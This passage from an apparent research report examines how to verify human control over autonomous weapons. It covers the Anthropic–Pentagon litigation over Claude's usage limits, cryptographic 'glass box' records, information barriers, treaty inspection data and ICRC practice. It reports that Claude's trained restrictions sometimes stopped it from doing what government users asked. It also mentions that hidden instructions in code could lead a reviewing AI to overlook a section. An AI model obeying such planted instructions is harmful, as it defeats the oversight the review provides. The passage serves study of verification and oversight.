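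The Pentagon argued that a private company should not decide which military functions are safe, and it did not want software that might refuse an order during an operation. On 26 February 2026, Anthropic publicly refused to drop its two exceptions. The next day, about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk a few days later.

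The court documents suggest that the contract terms gave Anthropic a promise but no way to check whether the Pentagon kept it. Contractors ran Claude on classified systems cut off from the internet, and the company's head of public sector work said that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model deployed there. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company said in a later filing that it has no visibility into its technology after deployment, and no "kill switch". Anthropic had a legal interest in stressing this, because the Pentagon had claimed that the company could sabotage its systems. But the Pentagon did not rebut the evidence, and the government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

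Anthropic could still ask questions. One of its executives had talked to a Pentagon software supplier about the use of Anthropic's technology in a military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, cited this conversation as one reason to consider Anthropic a risk. Lin noted that Michael had not identified any attempt to stop the operation. A supplier that depends on Pentagon contracts may well decide it is safer not to ask such questions.

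Michael also said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them for permission whenever it needed an exception to the limits. The company would have learned about some sensitive uses in advance from such calls, but they would not have revealed violations by officials who didn't call.

### Limits built into the model

Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which the company can do without seeing what the customer is doing. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court found that these restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic later resolved these problems.

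A model can enforce a rule by refusing only if it can recognise the forbidden use. Suppose a contractor asks a model to outline every military truck in a series of images. The model cannot tell from the images whether an analyst will review the outlines later or a munition will use them immediately to attack a truck. If a model on an isolated network does refuse, its maker won't know unless the customer complains.

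The appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September 2026 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

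A month earlier, Lin had ruled for Anthropic in the California case, calling the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The two courts applied different statutes. The statute in the California case requires a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" it, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The Washington court held that training restrictions into a model can count as manipulation even without bad intent.

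On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the litigation was continuing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Unless the ruling is overturned, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The case concerns the government's power to exclude a supplier, so winning would not give Anthropic a right to see how the Pentagon uses Claude. Lin wrote that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the Pentagon could switch to a company with no such limits, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that there were many such companies.

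### Which disclosures deserve more trust?

Suppliers choose what to publish, and they have money at stake. According to the Institute for Human Rights and Business, Microsoft was alarmed by its exposure under European law, so its second review may have been more thorough partly because the servers were in the Netherlands and Ireland. A supplier might worry less if an army stored the same recordings in its own country.

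A disclosure is more credible when it harms the person or company that makes it. Microsoft had nothing to gain from admitting that journalists had found something its first review missed. The officer who described the 20-second checks was describing his or her own conduct. Anthropic's insistence that Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons is harder to judge. It put at risk several hundred million dollars in expected annual public sector revenue, but the company also markets itself to other customers as careful.

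Investigators can learn more from a leak if they use it to ask the supplier a narrow question. In May 2025, Microsoft looked into a broad charge that its technology had harmed people in Gaza and found no evidence of this. In August, journalists named a unit, a type of data and a country, and within two months Microsoft had found matching entries in its own accounts. A humanitarian organisation that learned of a particular munition from a leak could ask the manufacturer how many software updates it had delivered, when, and whether any had changed the list of targets.

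## Could a state prove human control without revealing the weapon?

Outsiders learned about Lavender and the Azure archive because insiders chose to talk. A state that wanted people to believe its account of a strike could prepare by sealing its records so that any later change would be detectable. It could then prove what an operator did without publishing the weapon's software.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, designed such a scheme for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want a ban. They assumed a treaty that would prohibit most autonomous weapons but allow remotely operated ones. The same drone could be either, depending on one software setting. Armed forces would be unlikely to let inspectors read the software. Even if they did, Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible*, they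 could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking after each attack whether a person had ordered it.

### How the glass box works

The scheme relies on hashes, the short codes that can also reveal tampering with data copied from a captured drone. A common method, SHA-256, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character code beginning 2cf24dba. With a capital H, the code begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a long video from its hash, or to make a second video with the same hash, so a state can hand over the hash and keep the video.

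1. The operator's console records the engagement. The record covers the moments up to the attack command and includes what the operator saw on the screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. The state keeps this record. A "glass box" at the console stores the hash of the record and the time of the attack command. Gubrud and Altmann chose the name because everyone would know the box's hardware and software, unlike those of a black box.
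3. A second glass box on the weapon detects the launch or shot and stores the time, along with a hash of the weapon's own data. Immediately afterwards, the console sends its hash and time to the weapon's box, which shows that the two were in contact.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, copy the hashes and times, and check that the boxes are working and properly installed.
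5. If someone disputes a strike, the organisation asks the state for the record and calculates its hash again. If the result matches the stored hash, nobody has altered the record since the box stored it.

In an invented example, an operator attacks a truck with a missile from a remotely piloted drone.

| Time | What happens | Where the time is stored |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05:06.0 | The operator selects the truck on her screen | The state's record |
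| 14:05:12.4 | She gives the command to attack | The console's glass box, with the hash of the record |
| 14:05:13.1 | The missile leaves the drone | The drone's glass box |
| 14:05:16.0 | The drone receives the console's hash and time | The drone's glass box |

Five months later, a relief organisation complains that the truck was carrying food. The state hands over its record, and the hash matches. It would not match if officers had cut out the frames that showed an emblem on the truck's roof. The launch came 0.7 seconds after the command, so the command could have caused it. If the drone's box had recorded the launch at 14:05:11.9, the drone would have fired half a second before the operator gave the command.

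This comparison works only if the two clocks agree. If the drone's clock had run one second slow, it would have recorded the same launch at 14:05:12.1, before the command, and the crew would have wrongly looked guilty. The inspectors would need to test the clocks as well as the boxes.

They would also have to find the right record, because neither the hash nor the time shows where the strike took place. If the armed force carried out 200 attacks spread evenly over that day, and witnesses could place the strike within a 20-minute period, about three records would fit, and the state might have to open all of them.

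### Altmann's 2024 version

Altmann kept the basic design and worked out when the state would have to open its records. Live monitoring could help the enemy, so he would let the state wait until the information no longer mattered to the fighting, probably some months and not much more than a year. The treaty organisation could investigate attacks picked at random or ones that looked suspicious. An attack might look suspicious if a weapon had reacted too fast for a human, or if a swarm had split into more groups than the available operators could control.

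If software had chosen the target in 2 per cent of attacks, the organisation would need to open about 150 records at random to have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of those attacks. It would still have to recognise from the record that software had chosen the target.

Inspectors cannot collect anything from a weapon that destroys itself in the attack, so Altmann suggests that such a weapon send its data to the control station just before it strikes, and that the station calculate both hashes. This is weaker than the original scheme, because all the surviving evidence comes from one place under the state's control. It also fails if jamming cuts the link before the weapon has sent its data.

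Gubrud and Altmann expected a thief who stole the treaty organisation's list to find only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the times stored with them would reveal how many attacks each console had ordered and when. An enemy could use this to learn something about how an air force works. The same list could give investigators the total number of engagements, which they usually lack. The organisation could publish yearly totals and keep the exact times secret.

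The technology would be cheap by military standards. Altmann notes that armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks, so they would mainly have to add the glass boxes and some widely available software. He thinks the main obstacle is political, and he disagrees with the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". But his case against the commission relies on a design that hasn't been tested. He writes that researchers still need to test the scheme in simulations and then on hardware, and to study how states might cheat.

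### What a matching hash leaves open

A hash can prove that a record has not changed, but not that it was true, because the state's own cameras and console supply everything in it. A state could cheat by letting software select the targets and filming a soldier pressing a button each time. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command, and they aim for evidence that is difficult to forge.

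In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) face the same difficulty with a similar scheme for tracking warheads. They argue that the United States and Russia have strong reasons to keep their warhead inventories accurate, since a lost warhead could be stolen or used without permission. An army has some reason to keep accurate records of its attacks, because it uses them for training and internal investigations, but a staged video of an operator's hands would not endanger the army itself.

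The operator in the example had 6.4 seconds between selecting the truck and attacking it. The record would show this interval, but not whether she used it to think, and the hash would still match if she had taken half a second. The record also might not include the minutes before she selected the truck, when she might have watched it being loaded. A treaty would have to specify how much earlier footage the state must seal and what counts as a real decision. Gubrud and Altmann wanted it to require an unmistakable action by the operator to select a target when there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack.

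The image on her screen could also have been wrong. Software might have outlined the truck in red and labelled it "rocket launcher". Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. A glass box could preserve the label as evidence but could not detect that it was wrong. In Minab, people reportedly approved a school as a target because of outdated intelligence, and a sealed record of their approval would still have matched its hash.

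This applies only to weapons the state has registered. A drone without a glass box leaves no hash, so after a strike the owner can deny that the drone was involved. Investigators would then have to rely on the evidence from recovered drones that Kallenborn describes. Under the treaty, however, a recovered drone with no glass box would itself be evidence of a breach.

### Weapons without a command for each target

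The scheme has to change for autonomous weapons that a treaty permits. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some systems that shoot down missiles arriving too fast for a person to react, as long as someone supervises the systems and they protect a place or vehicle with people in it. The GGE's mandate does not commit states to a ban, so a future treaty might also allow weapons like the radar-seeking munition, subject to limits.

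Nobody approves the munition's individual strikes, so the sealed record would instead have to contain the activation order, the area, the duration and the permitted types of target. It should also include hashes of the software and the signature library, so that the state could not later claim the munition had carried a different version.

Suppose the crew launches the munition at 06:00 with the usual rectangle and a limit of 90 minutes, and it destroys a transmitter at 07:12. Inspectors learn the time of the strike from witnesses and its position from the crater. When the state opens the record, they can see that the strike came after 72 minutes and inside the rectangle, and they can check whether this type of transmitter was on the list. If the strike had come at 07:41, after 101 minutes, either the munition had exceeded its limit or the crew had given the inspectors a false order.

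Such records could help to check compliance with a rule already in American policy. Directive 3000.09, as quoted in the 2020 paper *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, requires a weapon to finish an engagement within the time that commanders and operators intend or, if it cannot, to stop or ask the operator for further input. Inspectors would need to see the intended time, when the engagement ended, and any request for input.

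The activation order shows what the crew allowed, but not why the munition attacked. Inspectors would need the munition's attack log to determine that. The munition would have to transmit this log before it hit the target, but the transmission could reveal its position, and jamming might block the signal.

A hash can hide a video because the footage is too detailed to guess, but an activation order has only a few fields. With 600 possible durations, 20 target types and 10,000 map squares, there are 120 million combinations. An enemy with the hash could try them all on a laptop within minutes and discover the order. The state can prevent this by adding a long random number to the order before calculating the hash, and keeping the number secret until it opens the record.

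Perry and Zhukov's warhead system could offer still more secrecy. Whenever a warhead moves or its status changes, the owner adds a sealed entry to a chain. The owner also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. For example, the owner can prove that a warhead has not gone to a prohibited location, without disclosing where the warhead is. From time to time, the other side can challenge the owner to open selected entries. A state might similarly prove that a strike fell inside the sealed rectangle without revealing the rectangle's borders.

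Perry and Zhukov combine American and Russian hash functions to deal with mutual suspicion, so the seal holds as long as either function is secure. Their team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. No treaty uses the system yet.

### Other ways to keep the weapon secret

The glass box protects records of particular attacks. Other designs let outsiders check the weapon itself, or the people and code behind it, while limiting what information they can take away.

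| Design | What the state reveals | Whom or what the outsider must trust | Tried on weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass box | The times of attacks, and later the records of selected ones | The boxes, the state's cameras and its register of weapons | No reported trial |
| Inspectors with clearance | Potentially almost everything, but only to a few people | The inspectors, who cannot publish their evidence | Yes, in British and American warhead exercises |
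| Closed test | Whether the weapon passed | The test facility, and the state's word that the fielded weapon is the same | No reported trial in this form |
| Information barrier | Whether an object has an agreed property | The measuring device and the surroundings in which it is used | Yes, on nuclear weapon components |
| Automated code review | Any breaches found | The reviewing software, and the state's claim to have submitted all the code | No reported trial |

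**Inspectors with clearance.** The most direct solution is to let a few outsiders see the secrets and report only their conclusions. The US Department of Energy (2017) describes joint work with Britain on monitoring warheads, in which the two countries could exchange classified information under a 1958 defence agreement. They could do this because they were already close nuclear allies. Few governments would trust a neutral organisation as much, and everyone else would have to accept the inspectors' conclusions without seeing the reasons for them.

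Rival states have given each other's inspectors more limited access. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both sides' inspectors could look for banned missiles without reading the design documents for permitted ones. Inspectors outside a drone factory would have a much harder job, because an autonomous drone and a remotely operated one can look identical on a truck.

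Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests placing full-time auditors inside AI organisations. His model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors who worked beside a munition's programmers would probably notice more than visiting auditors, but they may be hard to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

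**Closed tests.** An auditor could choose 300 civilian radar signals and have the munition's software process them inside a sealed facility. The facility would release only a pass or a fail, with a pass meaning that the software attacked none of the signals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes similar tests for AI models, which would run in a protected part of a computer chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. Neither side would see the other's sensitive data, and inspectors would check that the model tested is the one in use.

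Giving the auditor a single result for the whole test helps protect the secret threshold for an attack. If the auditor could send signals one at a time and see each answer, ten well-chosen signals could narrow the threshold to about a thousandth of its possible range (2¹⁰ = 1,024). But a single result does not show which signal caused a failure, so the auditor has to rely on the owner to find and fix the problem before the next test.

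Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and that the science of testing AI models is still immature. A useful test may be easier to write for a munition, which is a narrower subject than a general AI model, but the facility would have to repeat the test after every update.

Nuclear scientists have the most practical experience of this problem. An inspector from a country without nuclear weapons is not allowed to learn how a warhead is built, because that would help spread the technology. An information barrier measures a secret object and displays only an agreed result.

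In 2007, Britain and Norway began to develop a device that could check a plutonium sample without showing the inspector the measurements. A detector measured the sample's gamma radiation, and an electronic unit worked out whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed threshold. The inspector saw only a pass or a fail. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the team tested the device in 2012 on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, then improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014. The device worked in the laboratory, but the team was still considering how to interpret a result from an unknown object in the field.

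Sandia National Laboratories' *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (2007) describes a system for authenticating nuclear weapons and their components. Sandia tested it in 1999 at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads. American scientists later demonstrated another information barrier to a Russian delegation. It measured a real weapon component against six criteria, such as whether it contained at least 500 grams of plutonium. The Russians first watched the system measure two unclassified samples with its readings visible, then chose one for it to measure again with the readings hidden, so they could check that it still gave the right answers.

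*Attribute Verification and Information Barriers Design and Implementation* states that the measuring system must be unclassified, even if the data are secret, so that everyone can study its design. A defence ministry therefore could not bring its own sealed tester to an inspection of the munition and ask the inspectors to trust its result.

Even a trustworthy device can leave inspectors unsure. In a 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, Norwegians played the inspectors and the British played the hosts. For security reasons, the hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the warhead container was made. The Norwegians left unable to tell whether someone could trick the detector or remove material by another route. A US-British exercise in 2010 and 2011 also showed that confidence in such inspections "could be easily disrupted", according to the Federation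 of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

It is also harder to find a suitable property to measure in a munition. The plutonium ratio is a physical quantity that a host cannot easily change after the inspectors leave, but whether a munition will attack a civilian radar depends on its software, its library and the signals it receives. An information barrier would suit a simpler question, such as whether the fuse stops the munition within a declared time, or whether the installed software has the same hash as the version that passed a closed test.

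**Automated code review.** In his 2026 paper, Scher also proposes that an AI system read all the code at organisations that might break an agreement, and report only what bears on compliance. Human inspectors would learn that a certain program broke the rules without seeing its code. For the munition, the AI system could look for any sequence of steps that leads to an attack outside the area or time limit set by the user.

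According to Scher, the two main difficulties for inspectors are verifying that the right review takes place every time it should, and knowing that the reviewing AI is competent and that nobody can manipulate it. A programmer might, for example, hide instructions in the code that lead the AI to overlook a section. The state would worry that the AI could leak secrets, since it can read everything. Both sides would therefore want to control the computer it runs on.

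In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest clusters of computers that both sides can physically secure, where software could check models, data and code confidentially. They note that many of the technologies in their plan do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. A related idea is to save hashes of a model during training so that inspectors can check them later, but this still "requires R&D" according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

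These proposals are also designed for much larger systems. Baker and colleagues deal with projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and such projects are hard to hide. A munition may need only one small computer, and a state could write a second version of its software in an ordinary office, which a review of the declared code would not detect.

### How often do treaties include independent checks?

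Most of these designs need a treaty that gives someone the right to inspect, and such treaties are uncommon. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examines 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Under some of the others, states could raise concerns with one another or had to report on themselves, but nobody checked the reports.

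The researchers describe the strictest level, "verified compliance", as checks by an independent body. *Who Watches?*, a separate analysis of the same database by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, suggests that this is too generous. It found 99 verification mechanisms in 31 of the 128 agreements. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more parties, they did so under 53 per cent, and an international body carried out the inspections under the rest. Only about one mechanism in five involved an international body, the arrangement that Gubrud and Altmann's scheme assumes.

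Treaties with many parties also tend to have weaker checks. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored agreements from 0 to 100 for strength of verification, with extra weight for features such as deep access and inspections that start automatically. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union, came first with about 59. The Biological Weapons Convention, which most of the world's states have joined, scored about 19. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern. The paper attributes that pattern more to politics than to how dangerous the weapons are. Washington and Moscow each wanted to inspect the other and could insist on it.

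Those conditions have become rarer. Wan, Tefera and colleagues found 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START nuclear treaty, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

States may not use the inspection rights they have. Scher notes that no government has ever used its right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments hesitate to accuse a state with a powerful protector, and they recommend inspection triggers that do not require an accusation. Altmann's random checks would be one such trigger, because the treaty organisation could open a record without anyone alleging a crime.

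A state could begin sealing its records before a treaty is in place. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and later confirm that a recording is authentic. A government could start with one type of drone and use a neutral university as the intermediary. But the government could decide which attacks to include, and if the hash for a disputed strike were missing, the intermediary could not tell whether the government had withheld it or had never carried out the strike.

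## How do access limits change humanitarian work?

The ICRC has long kept the confidences of armed forces, so a government that wanted a neutral intermediary to hold its sealed records might turn to it first. Keeping one side's military secrets could lose the ICRC the trust of the other sides in a war, which it needs to do its work. Humanitarian organisations therefore have their own reasons to be careful about accepting detailed access to a weapon, even though their work suffers when they have none.

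### How the ICRC responds to a violation

*Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005) explains what the ICRC does when it learns of a violation of international humanitarian law. The ICRC published these guidelines so that governments and other parties could largely predict how it would act.

The ICRC starts by talking privately with the party involved. Suppose its delegates learn that the radar-seeking munition has destroyed a radar at a civil airport. They would take their findings to the air force that launched it, and perhaps recommend that crews keep the target area away from airports. They would expect the air force not to share any part of their report.

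If the air force takes no notice, the ICRC can discreetly approach a third party, usually another government, that has influence over the air force and will keep the matter confidential. It can also announce that its dialogue with the air force is going badly, without describing the violations in detail. It does this partly so that nobody mistakes its silence for "tacit approval".

The ICRC condemns a specific violation in public only when all of these conditions hold:

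- The violations are major, and the party has repeated them or is likely to.
- ICRC delegates saw the violations themselves, or reliable and verifiable sources have established that they happened and on what scale.
- Private talks, and any approach to third parties, have failed to stop them.
- Publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened.

This procedure is poorly suited to software faults. Delegates can see a burnt-out airport radar, but they cannot see why the munition dived at it and will rarely have a verifiable source for what the software did. They could still condemn repeated attacks on airports because, whatever caused the strikes, an air force that keeps using the munition in the same way is probably neglecting precautions.

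The ICRC does not act as a commission of inquiry, testify about specific violations, or give confidential documents to courts and investigators. If it audited the munition in confidence and found a fault, the families of people killed could not expect to use its report in court. In a memorandum on its right to withhold confidential information, the ICRC calls confidentiality essential to building the trust that lets it reach people in war, talk to the warring parties and keep its staff safe.

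### What secret weapon data could cost the ICRC

The ICRC wrote its guidelines for violations, but a weapon audit could damage the same trust. Suppose the munition's owner gives the ICRC the signature library and trial results during a war. ICRC staff also visit prisons and hospitals on the enemy's side. The enemy's officers might suspect the ICRC of helping to improve a weapon that attacks them, and the owner might fear that someone on the enemy's side would bribe or threaten a delegate to get the library. Either side could delay a visa or turn back a convoy on suspicion alone.

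The ICRC could also learn of a danger it was not free to mention. Suppose the trial results show the munition often mistakes one model of fishing-boat radar for a military one. If delegates warned fishermen to switch these radars off, they would reveal the weakness, and the enemy could fit the same model to its decoys. But if they said nothing, fishermen could die from a fault the ICRC knew about. The delegates would probably press the owner to correct the software or stop flying the munition near harbours, but they could not force it to do either.

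A capable attacker has already broken into the ICRC's computers. According to the ICRC (2022), hackers entered its servers on 9 November 2021 through a security hole it had not yet patched. A security company working for the ICRC noticed an anomaly within 70 days. On 18 January 2022, the ICRC determined that the hackers had gained access to the personal data of more than 515,000 people, including missing people, their families and detainees. The ICRC had encrypted the data, but the hackers could pose as legitimate users and read it anyway. They had written some of their code specifically for the ICRC's servers.

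The ICRC presumes the hackers copied the data, though as of June 2022 it knew of no case where the data had been published or sold. It would not speculate about who the hackers were. The Soufan Center's *Cyber Attack on ICRC Jeopardizes Vast Personal Data* (2022) suggests the attacker was sophisticated and may have been a state.

The stolen files came from a programme that reunites families. An enemy air force would have a much stronger reason to steal a munition's signature library. Auditors could reduce this risk by reading the library on the owner's premises and taking no copies, but they would remember some of it, and their next posting might be on the other side of the front.

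A government could also use a favourable audit to promote a weapon. A defence minister might tell parliament that the ICRC had examined the munition, without adding that it had seen only last year's software and had advised against using the munition near harbours. Confidentiality would stop the ICRC from correcting him in any detail. The ICRC already guards against similar political use of its work after attacks. According to its guidelines, if a government asks it to record the consequences of a violation, it sends a delegation only after receiving assurances that nobody will use its presence for political ends.

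The ICRC reserves the right to publish its whole report on a prison visit if a government quotes from it selectively. It could hardly do the same after a weapon audit, because the full report would contain the secrets it had promised to keep. It would need the weapon's owner to agree in advance on a short public statement that named the software version and test conditions and said that the ICRC had not approved the weapon.

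### Organisations that publish

Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, unlike the ICRC, depend on publication for their influence. Most of what they know about a weapon comes from witnesses, images and wreckage, so an enemy would gain less by stealing their files. Their witnesses' names still need as much protection as the ICRC's files.

These organisations can lose access to a country because of publicity. In April 2022, Russia's justice ministry cancelled the registration of both organisations' offices there. Their reputation also depends on the accuracy of every finding, because a government can use one mistake to cast doubt on the rest of their findings. Amnesty therefore had good reason to be cautious about the type of missile that hit the school in Minab, even when other outlets were not.

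When a campaign group and the ICRC work on the same case, the group can publicly name a munition that has struck three airports, while the ICRC asks the air force about those strikes in private. But the ICRC cannot share the air force's answers, so the group may spend months investigating a fault that the air force has already admitted to the ICRC.

### Starting after people are hurt

Before a munition's first flight, an auditor with access to its signature library could find a civilian radar listed there. Humanitarian organisations without that access usually learn of the problem after the munition has hit something.

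When access is refused, survivors and local monitors have to supply much of the evidence. A survivor who saw a drone for a few seconds may have to describe it to several investigators in turn. Local monitors may have to photograph fragments lying beside unexploded munitions. None of them can find out how the software selected the target, although the system's owner might be able to look it up in the attack log.

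People harmed in places that investigators cannot reach may never be counted. This happens even with landmines, whose casualties organisations have counted for decades. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *So viele Opfer durch Landminen wie seit 2020 nicht mehr* (2026), the experts who compiled the 2026 casualty figures acknowledge that the true number is probably higher because not every death and injury is recorded as a mine casualty.

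Humanitarian advice to commanders is also weaker without access. The ICRC holds that users must understand how a weapon's sensors and software measure their surroundings, and whether darkness, weather or enemy countermeasures could affect them. Its delegates can ask a commander whether he knows these things about the munition, but without the trial results they cannot warn him of a specific fault, such as a receiver that confuses two kinds of radar in heavy rain. The commander may not have seen the results either.

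General advice, such as to keep away from airports, would prevent some mistaken strikes but not those caused by a fault that neither the delegate nor the commander suspects. The delegate could at least give the commander questions to put to his own country's testers, who could answer him without showing the ICRC anything.

### What surgeons learned about landmines

The ICRC has already helped bring about a ban on one kind of autonomous weapon without using any manufacturer's secret records. It regards landmines that a person or vehicle sets off as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because nobody decides when each one explodes.

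Much of its evidence came from operating theatres. According to *Antipersonnel mines*, an article in an eye-health journal, people thought mine injuries were much like other war wounds until surgeons had to treat large numbers of them. In *Injuries from antipersonnel mines*, Coupland and Korver (1991) used a year's records from two ICRC hospitals to sort 757 patients by how the mine had injured them.

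| What happened | Patients | Typical injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The patient stood on a buried mine | 201 (27%) | Loss of a foot or lower leg, with less severe injuries elsewhere |
| Fragments from a mine hit the patient | 369 (49%) | Scattered wounds, often in the legs |
| The patient was handling a mine | 41 (5%) | Severe injuries to the hands and face |
| The records were unclear | 146 (19%) | A mixture |

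Patients who had stood on a mine needed 4.6 operations on average, and about three quarters of them needed blood transfusions. Patients with fragment wounds needed an average of 2.5 operations. A surgeon in a poorly supplied hospital could use these figures to plan, and diplomats could learn from them what mines did to people who survived.

The ICRC later built a larger database. *Victims of Antipersonnel Mines* (Coupland and Russbach, 1994) reports that it held data on 17,414 people wounded in the conflicts in Afghanistan, Cambodia and Sudan, with detailed records for 3,264 mine patients. Of these patients, 1,284 (39.3 per cent) lost one lower limb and 110 (3.4 per cent) lost both. The study counted 32.4 per cent as non-combatants, meaning women and girls, boys under 16 and men over 50. This probably understates the civilian share, because a 30-year-old male farmer would have counted as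 a combatant.

The database did not show how many people mines had injured overall. Coupland and Russbach estimated that probably fewer than 10 per cent of Afghan mine victims reached an ICRC hospital. Many of the patients in the 1991 study arrived more than six hours after the explosion, so the most severely injured had often died on the way. The surgeons could still establish, without a total or an error rate, that mines were maiming large numbers of people who were not fighting.

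In April 1993, the ICRC's medical division brought 60 soldiers, diplomats, doctors, lawyers and other experts to Montreux, Switzerland. It also invited mine manufacturers, who did not reply. Some participants wanted a complete ban, while others preferred to start by banning mines that were undetectable or did not destroy themselves. The participants concluded that finding and removing a mine cost 100 times as much as buying and laying it.

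Military experts whom the ICRC consulted in January 1994 generally thought antipersonnel mines were necessary, although they acknowledged the enormous humanitarian problem. The following month, the ICRC's president, Cornelio Sommaruga, publicly called for a worldwide ban. The ICRC began a public campaign in 1995. A study it commissioned from a retired officer, published in 1996, found little evidence that the mines had been decisive in past wars.

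The ICRC could campaign openly because it was criticising a weapon, not revealing what a particular army had told it in private. From the start, its surgeons had been careful about this. Coupland and Korver withheld the locations of their two hospitals because of the organisation's neutrality and impartiality.

The parties to the CCW had restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996. Most states considered this insufficient, and in 1997 they banned antipersonnel mines in a separate treaty. It is hard to say how much the surgeons' figures contributed, because the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, Human Rights Watch and Handicap International were also campaigning, and several governments were willing to negotiate outside the CCW.

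### Watching the ban

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) has published its *Landmine Monitor* every year since 1999. Human Rights Watch and four other organisations sit on the committee that oversees the research, according to *Landmine Monitor 2025* (ICBL, 2025). The researchers have no right to inspect arsenals, but they record who uses, makes and destroys mines, and how many people are hurt.

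By the 2025 edition, the campaign had recorded 165,724 casualties since the treaty took effect in 1999, Common Dreams reported. These figures also include people injured by other explosives left over from war. The 2026 edition counted at least 6,929 casualties in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians. Myanmar had 1,891 and Syria 1,602, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Many of those hurt in Syria were returning home after the fighting.

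The *Landmine Monitor* shows that outsiders can monitor compliance with a weapons treaty for decades without inspectors. In the latest edition, researchers used images from Iran to report that American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines in or near populated areas in March 2026 (Common Dreams, *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*, 2026). They could work from images because a mine lying on the ground has a recognisable shape.

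But monitors cannot stop a state from leaving a treaty. The landmine ban binds 162 states, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently withdrawn, citing the threat from Russia, and Poland plans to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines.

### Can doctors recognise an autonomous attack?

A foot torn off from below is strong evidence of a buried mine. But a loitering munition leaves the same fragments in a patient's body whether an operator or the software selected the target. A surgeon could record a drone as the cause if the patient had seen or heard one, but the patient could not know whether it was operating autonomously. Hospitals could therefore count drone injuries fairly well without learning how many of the drones were autonomous.

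The contrast with landmines is only partial, because Coupland and Korver also relied partly on testimony in their 1991 study. About half the patients had scattered fragment wounds, which surgeons might otherwise have attributed to a grenade or a shell. Coupland and Korver sorted patients largely by the recorded circumstances of the injury, such as "stood on a mine".

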